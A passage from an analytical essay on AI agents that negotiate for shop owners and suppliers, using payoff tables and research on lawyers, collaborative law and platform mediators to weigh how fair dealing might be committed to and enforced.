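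The tough agent gets 28 from a default agent that misreads it and 16 otherwise. A selfish owner then does better by keeping the default if more than about 13% of suppliers also use it. The earlier result that a selfish owner should always be tough in a single deal assumed that suppliers wouldn't react to the agent's toughness, so the two results are consistent.

The 13% threshold is optimistic, because a tough supplier can exploit what it learns from the agent's first offer. If this shifts 1 from the default agent to the tough one whenever the default recognizes toughness, the threshold rises to about 41%. If one owner in ten switched each year, an invented rate, the default's share would fall below that in the ninth year. From then on, even an owner who understood the figures and cared only about money would prefer a tough agent.

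Providers have their own reasons to offer a tougher agent. If rivals use an always-fair default, a provider could truthfully advertise that its tough agent gains 40% more (28 instead of 20). The claim would become false once everyone had bought the tough agent, because each side would then average 16. A conditionally fair default would largely remove this selling point, because a tough agent would gain less against it (17.20) than another default agent would (19.96).

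A provider could still test its tough agent against old or gentle agents and publish those results. Owners who compare products by price would have trouble seeing the difference, and a provider with a fair default might lose customers because of those results, even if its own agent earned them more. To prevent that, it would need a rule that also bound its rivals.

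## What could hold a user's stated values in place?

Without anyone else's agreement, shop owners can make it harder for themselves to toughen their agents on impulse. They still can't make suppliers deal fairly, and a provider can't bind its rivals on its own. What this restraint costs an owner depends on how the other side bargains.

### What an owner can do alone

An owner could set a floor that the agent must respect and that the owner can lower only by confirming the change twice. In a firm, the second confirmation could come from a director instead of the purchasing manager.

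Suppose the floor requires the agent to leave the supplier at least half of the surplus. This costs the shop nothing against a tough supplier, who gets half or more in every deal in the payoff table. The agent can still open at 65, concede slowly and average 16. The floor matters only with a fair supplier, where it stops the agent from taking 28, and an owner who sets it intends to give up 8 of that 28. A floor on manner, such as "always meet the supplier halfway", costs more because it leaves the shop with 12 instead of 16 whenever the supplier is tough.

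To apply a floor on shares, the agent has to estimate the supplier's costs. If it assumes costs of 60 when they are really 50, it will insist on paying 80, and the supplier will get 30 of the surplus of 50. A floor on honesty doesn't require this estimate, and it may also be the most useful kind, since only people's willingness to deceive shifted in the experiment by Mell and colleagues.

An owner could also agree that a harsher mandate takes effect only after a week. The delay costs 4 for every deal with a tough supplier that week, so a shop that makes one such deal loses 4, and a firm that makes fifty loses 200 unless it can postpone them. A delay gives anger time to pass, but it won't correct an incomplete savings report.

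A third option is an agent that asks the owner to reconsider. Jonker and colleagues base their hypothetical design on a real program, the Pocket Negotiator, which plots each bid by its estimated value to both sides. Their version would also mark the deals that fit the user's chosen idea of fairness. Opening bids are often lopsided, so the agent would raise doubts about fairness only near the end of the talks. They think a person can judge better than current software when the end is near. The owner can still choose a tougher mandate after being asked, so the check takes only the owner's time if the supplier stays tough, but it also won't hold back an owner who dismisses the question without thinking.

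An owner can also get around all three measures by opening an account with another provider. A firm can prevent this by writing the floor into purchasing rules that cover every agent it uses, but a sole owner can rewrite those rules too. Nobody appears to have tested whether floors or delays keep people closer to the mandates they first gave a negotiating agent.

### A penalty on tough bargaining

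Joint measures can change what the other side does. Suppose a trading platform charges a principal a penalty whenever their agent bargains tough. The table shows which kind of agent earns the shop more money.

| Penalty | Against a fair supplier | Against a tough supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Tough | Tough |
| Between 4 and 8 | Tough | Fair |
| Above 8 | Fair | Fair |

Tough bargaining earns 8 more than fair bargaining against a fair supplier (28 instead of 20) and 4 more against a tough one (16 instead of 12). A penalty above 8 for tough bargaining therefore makes fairness the better choice whatever the supplier does. If everyone responds by bargaining fairly, the penalty is never imposed.

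A smaller penalty can do harm. With a penalty of 6, a tough agent earns 22 against a fair one, and two tough agents average only 10 each. The best reply to a tough agent is then to give in and take 12, which is less than the 16 that side would have averaged with no penalty.

People who hate being behind need a stronger deterrent. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, an owner with α = 1 prefers to deal fairly with a tough supplier only if the penalty is above 10, because dealing fairly leaves the supplier far ahead.

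The penalty must be higher if the platform often fails to detect tough agents. If it catches one in four, the fine must exceed 32 for the average penalty to exceed 8. If it also wrongly fines 5% of fair agents, the fine must exceed 40, which is the entire surplus. At that level, fair principals lose an average of 2 per deal to wrongful fines.

### Who could prove that an agent was tough?

The platform can see every offer, but it can't tell from a demand for 100 whether the supplier is bargaining hard or has costs of 95. Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, explain this difficulty by distinguishing observable misconduct from verifiable misconduct. Misconduct is observable if the injured party knows that it happened, and verifiable if that party can prove it to a court or another enforcer. In their example, one side in a lawsuit accuses the other of abusing the exchange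 of evidence. The judge knows less about the documents than either party does, and both have reason to exaggerate.

If the supplier received the shop's fine, it would have a reason to accuse a fair shop, and if the platform kept the money, it would have a reason to rule that shops had bargained toughly even when they hadn't.

Some lies are easier to prove. If the shop's agent claims that a rival has quoted 70, the platform can ask to see the quote. It can also compare "we can't pay more than 70" with the limit in the agent's mandate, a record that human negotiators seldom leave. But the owner can get around that check by giving the agent a false limit of 70, which the agent then repeats because it has no reason to doubt it.

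A ban on lying would therefore catch some deception, but it wouldn't bring about an even split.

### Lawyers with reputations to lose

Clients in lawsuits face a similar dilemma, and Gilson and Mnookin argue that clients can solve it through their choice of lawyer. In their simplified lawsuit, two parties dispute $100, and each can share its information or hide it. If both share, they get $50 each. If both hide, each spends $15 to uncover some of what the other is hiding and ends up with $35. If only one hides, it gets $70 and the other gets $15. The clients will probably never sue each other again, so neither has a reputation to protect.

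Lawyers do have reputations, because they meet the same colleagues in case after case. Suppose some lawyers are known to cooperate, and both clients must reveal whom they have hired before the case begins. A client who has hired a cooperative lawyer and finds that the other side has hired a combative one can switch without penalty. Once the case begins, nobody can switch. Under these rules, a client never loses by starting with a cooperative lawyer.

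The same rules would work in the website example. A shop that starts with a fair agent gets 20 if the supplier's agent is also fair, and otherwise switches and averages 16. A shop that starts with a tough agent averages 16 either way, because a supplier with a fair agent will switch.

*Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* (Croson and Mnookin, 1997) reports a test of the idea with 86 Harvard law students. Each chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for real money. One agent always cooperated, one never did, and one followed whatever mixture the student specified. When students had to keep their first choice, 17.5% chose the cooperative agent. The share was 76.1% when students who chose that agent could switch after seeing a less cooperative opponent.

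Nine students saw such an opponent, and all nine dropped their cooperative agent. The 76.1% figure is from before those switches. Afterwards, 26 of the 46 students in that group (57%) still had a cooperative agent, more than three times the share in the other group.

The nine switches are direct evidence that people replace a cooperative agent when the other side won't cooperate, even before they have lost anything. Switching also earned them more money, so their choices don't show whether any of them wanted fairness for its own sake. The experiment guaranteed that each agent would behave as described, which is the hardest condition to meet in practice.

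### Where those reputations held and where they failed

A lawyer's promise to cooperate is believable if breaking it would cost the lawyer more in future fees than a client would pay for the betrayal. The opposing lawyer also has to notice the betrayal and tell others about it.

Gilson and Mnookin found these conditions among divorce lawyers in Northern California. Mnookin discussed the subject with 20 family law specialists, and five members of the local chapter of a professional academy gave longer interviews. The members knew one another and agreed on who was cooperative. They usually exchanged documents informally, and several cooperative lawyers turned away clients who wanted a fight. They rarely depended on a single client, which made it easier to resist pressure. Gilson and Mnookin call this evidence only suggestive because the sample was small.

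Divorce lawyers in Los Angeles and New York seemed more combative, although the academy had active chapters there too. Gilson and Mnookin attribute this partly to the size of those cities, which makes lawyers less likely to face an opponent they know.

Size was also a problem in commercial litigation. Fewer than a dozen American firms had more than 100 lawyers in 1960, but 251 did by 1986. Many firms had also begun to share profits according to the fees each lawyer brought in, so one important client could put pressure on a lawyer even in a huge firm. Some clients also wanted conflict because they profited from it. In New York during the 1970s, courts added interest of at most 6% to what a losing defendant owed, while market rates ranged from 10.5% to 21.5%. A defendant could therefore profit by delaying, and no lawyer's reputation can produce cooperation when one side gains from the fight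 itself.

The trend may have continued. Marcus (2013), in *Cooperation and Litigation*, suggests that American litigators may be less cooperative than ever and notes that some people partly blame clients.

*Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) examines a rival view of what lawyers do, that hiring one is itself the tough move, which each side makes to exploit the other or to avoid being exploited. Gilson and Mnookin thought evidence in an earlier version of the paper, from pay disputes involving New Jersey police officers, roughly fitted this view. But the parties in those disputes could do without lawyers, and Gilson and Mnookin limit their own argument to cases where both sides need one. If AI agents remain optional in most bargaining, the rival view may fit better.

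A large AI provider has an advantage over a lawyer working alone because no single customer can threaten its income. But the other side has little reason to rely on the provider's reputation for fairness if any customer can make the agent tougher with one sentence. Lawyers have the same problem, because professional rules generally let the client choose any lawful strategy and limit the lawyer's right to quit. Gilson and Mnookin suggest that a client who wants a cooperative lawyer should agree at the start that the lawyer may withdraw if they later disagree about strategy. A customer could similarly agree that the agent will stop work rather than bargain tough, and that the customer will have to use a different agent for tough bargaining.

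Replacing a lawyer in the middle of a case is expensive because the new one has to learn the facts, but a new AI agent can read the whole exchange in seconds. A platform would therefore have to stop both sides from changing agents during the talks. Each side would also need some proof of the other agent's policy, which is hard to provide for language models.

### When both lawyers must leave

Collaborative law, which people use mainly in divorce, makes the lawyers' commitment formal. According to *To Disclose or not to Disclose?*, both clients and both lawyers sign a contract. The lawyers may not represent these clients in court if the process fails, and the parties usually promise to disclose information voluntarily. In 2007, the American Bar Association approved the practice as long as clients know its benefits and risks.

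Voegele, Wray and Ousky (2007), in *Collaborative Law*, defend the disqualification clause as a way to strengthen commitment, make settlement talks safer and solve the prisoner's dilemma. The payoff table gives reason to doubt that the clause alone can solve the dilemma. Suppose the shop and the supplier each lose a deposit of K if their talks fail, as divorcing clients lose the money they paid their lawyers to learn the case. Two tough agents fail in 20% of cases, so each averages 16 − 0.2K. If K is above 20, that average is below 12, and the best reply to a tough agent is to give in. But a tough agent still takes 28 from a fair one, because they always reach a deal. A penalty for failure therefore pushes both sides to settle but doesn't make the settlement fair.

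If divorce worked the same way, weaker spouses might give up money they were legally owed. Department of Justice Canada's *The Emerging Phenomenon of Collaborative Family Law (CFL)* found no evidence of this, although it followed only a limited number of cases. The lawyers' culture may have helped prevent it. According to the report, they worked in close-knit groups that had invested heavily in a reputation for cooperation, which one member's adversarial conduct could damage for everyone.

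The clients were also unusual. The law professor John Lande reviewed ten studies of collaborative practice. According to the Resolution Systems Institute's summary of his review, almost all the clients were white, middle-aged, educated and affluent, and their most common reasons for choosing the process included protecting their children and keeping a good relationship. People like this might have settled amicably anyway, so purchasing managers with savings targets would be a harder test.

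Critics particularly dislike automatic disqualification. Kim (2024), in *The Act for Collaborative Law*, argues that every American state should respond to these critics by adopting a uniform law on the practice. For AI agents, disqualification would have little effect without a deposit, since the owner could replace the agent almost for free.

### Choosing agents as a game

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the choice of an agent as a game. Each principal picks a model, a prompt and tools. Their payoff is what they can expect to get when all the chosen agents interact, minus the cost of running their own agent. An outcome is stable if no principal could do better by changing only their own agent.

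In their main example, two principals bargain over a contract. Each chooses either a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The second principal can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens that side's bargaining position. The payoffs are illustrative.

| Outcome | First principal | Second principal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use cheap models, with the tool (stable) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
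| Both use strong models, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both use cheap models, without the tool (stable if the tool is banned) | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both principals would prefer the second outcome, but neither can reach it alone. Madmon and Tennenholtz therefore propose a mediator, such as a platform, that changes the conditions under which people choose their agents. It could ban some designs, attach payments or charges to them, recommend choices to the principals, or decide what information to reveal.

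Banning the tool in this example raises the two principals' total, but the second principal gets slightly less than before (3.85 instead of 3.90). That principal would therefore have a reason to oppose the ban.

These measures would not all work on the shop and the supplier. A recommendation to deal fairly does nothing if both care only about money, but it might be enough for two owners with β above 0.5, who only need a reason to expect fairness from each other.

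Rewards are expensive. A mediator would have to pay each side more than 8 in every fair deal, or more than 16 in total, to prevent an average loss of 8 from failed talks. A fine above 8 costs nothing if everyone obeys, so fines look better in theory, but they require proof of toughness, which is very hard to get.

### Objections to shared rules

A rule that protects fair dealing could also keep prices high. If competing web designers' agents all had to treat 80 as the fair price, the shop would pay 20 more than the competitive price of 60, as it would under a price-fixing agreement. A shared rule should therefore leave rivals free to undercut one another. A ban on invented quotes does this, because real quotes can still change the price.

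Markets might also correct themselves. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge this objection and answer that researchers should work out when mediation is necessary instead of assuming that it always is. In the website example, the financial case for a rule depends entirely on failed talks. Liang and Xu found that their agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time overall. If two tough agents agreed that often, each side would average 19.78 instead of 16, and a rule that made both agents fair would raise each side's average by only 0.22. Principals who care only about money would then have little reason to join, and supporters would have to defend the rule on grounds of fairness.

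Shared rules may favor large platforms, because a mediator needs control over what agents can do or pay. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that payments are hard to enforce in decentralized systems. A platform with that control could define toughness in a way that suits its biggest sellers, or learn both sides' limits and use them. A separate body that earns nothing from the trades would be a safer enforcer, though certification fees could still burden small providers more than large ones.

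A binding rule may also trap people who have changed their minds. The usual defense is that being able to bind oneself is a useful freedom. Gilson and Mnookin argue that a client who can't make a binding promise to cooperate has fewer options, because the other side won't trust them. A binding rule also differs from an agent that overrules its owner, because the owner agrees to the rule in advance. But the defense is weaker if the owner's values have really changed, and weaker still if the owner can't avoid the platform that imposed the rule.

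Letting owners leave the arrangement with notice would answer much of this objection. They could leave before any new negotiation but not during one, and their counterparts would learn that they had left. One lawyer told Gilson and Mnookin that when a client ordered him to stop cooperating, he said "en garde" to the other side's lawyer. He may have broken his duty to keep the client's plans secret by giving that warning. An owner who had agreed to such a warning from the start would have no secret to protect, and a supplier that received it could switch to a tougher agent before losing anything.
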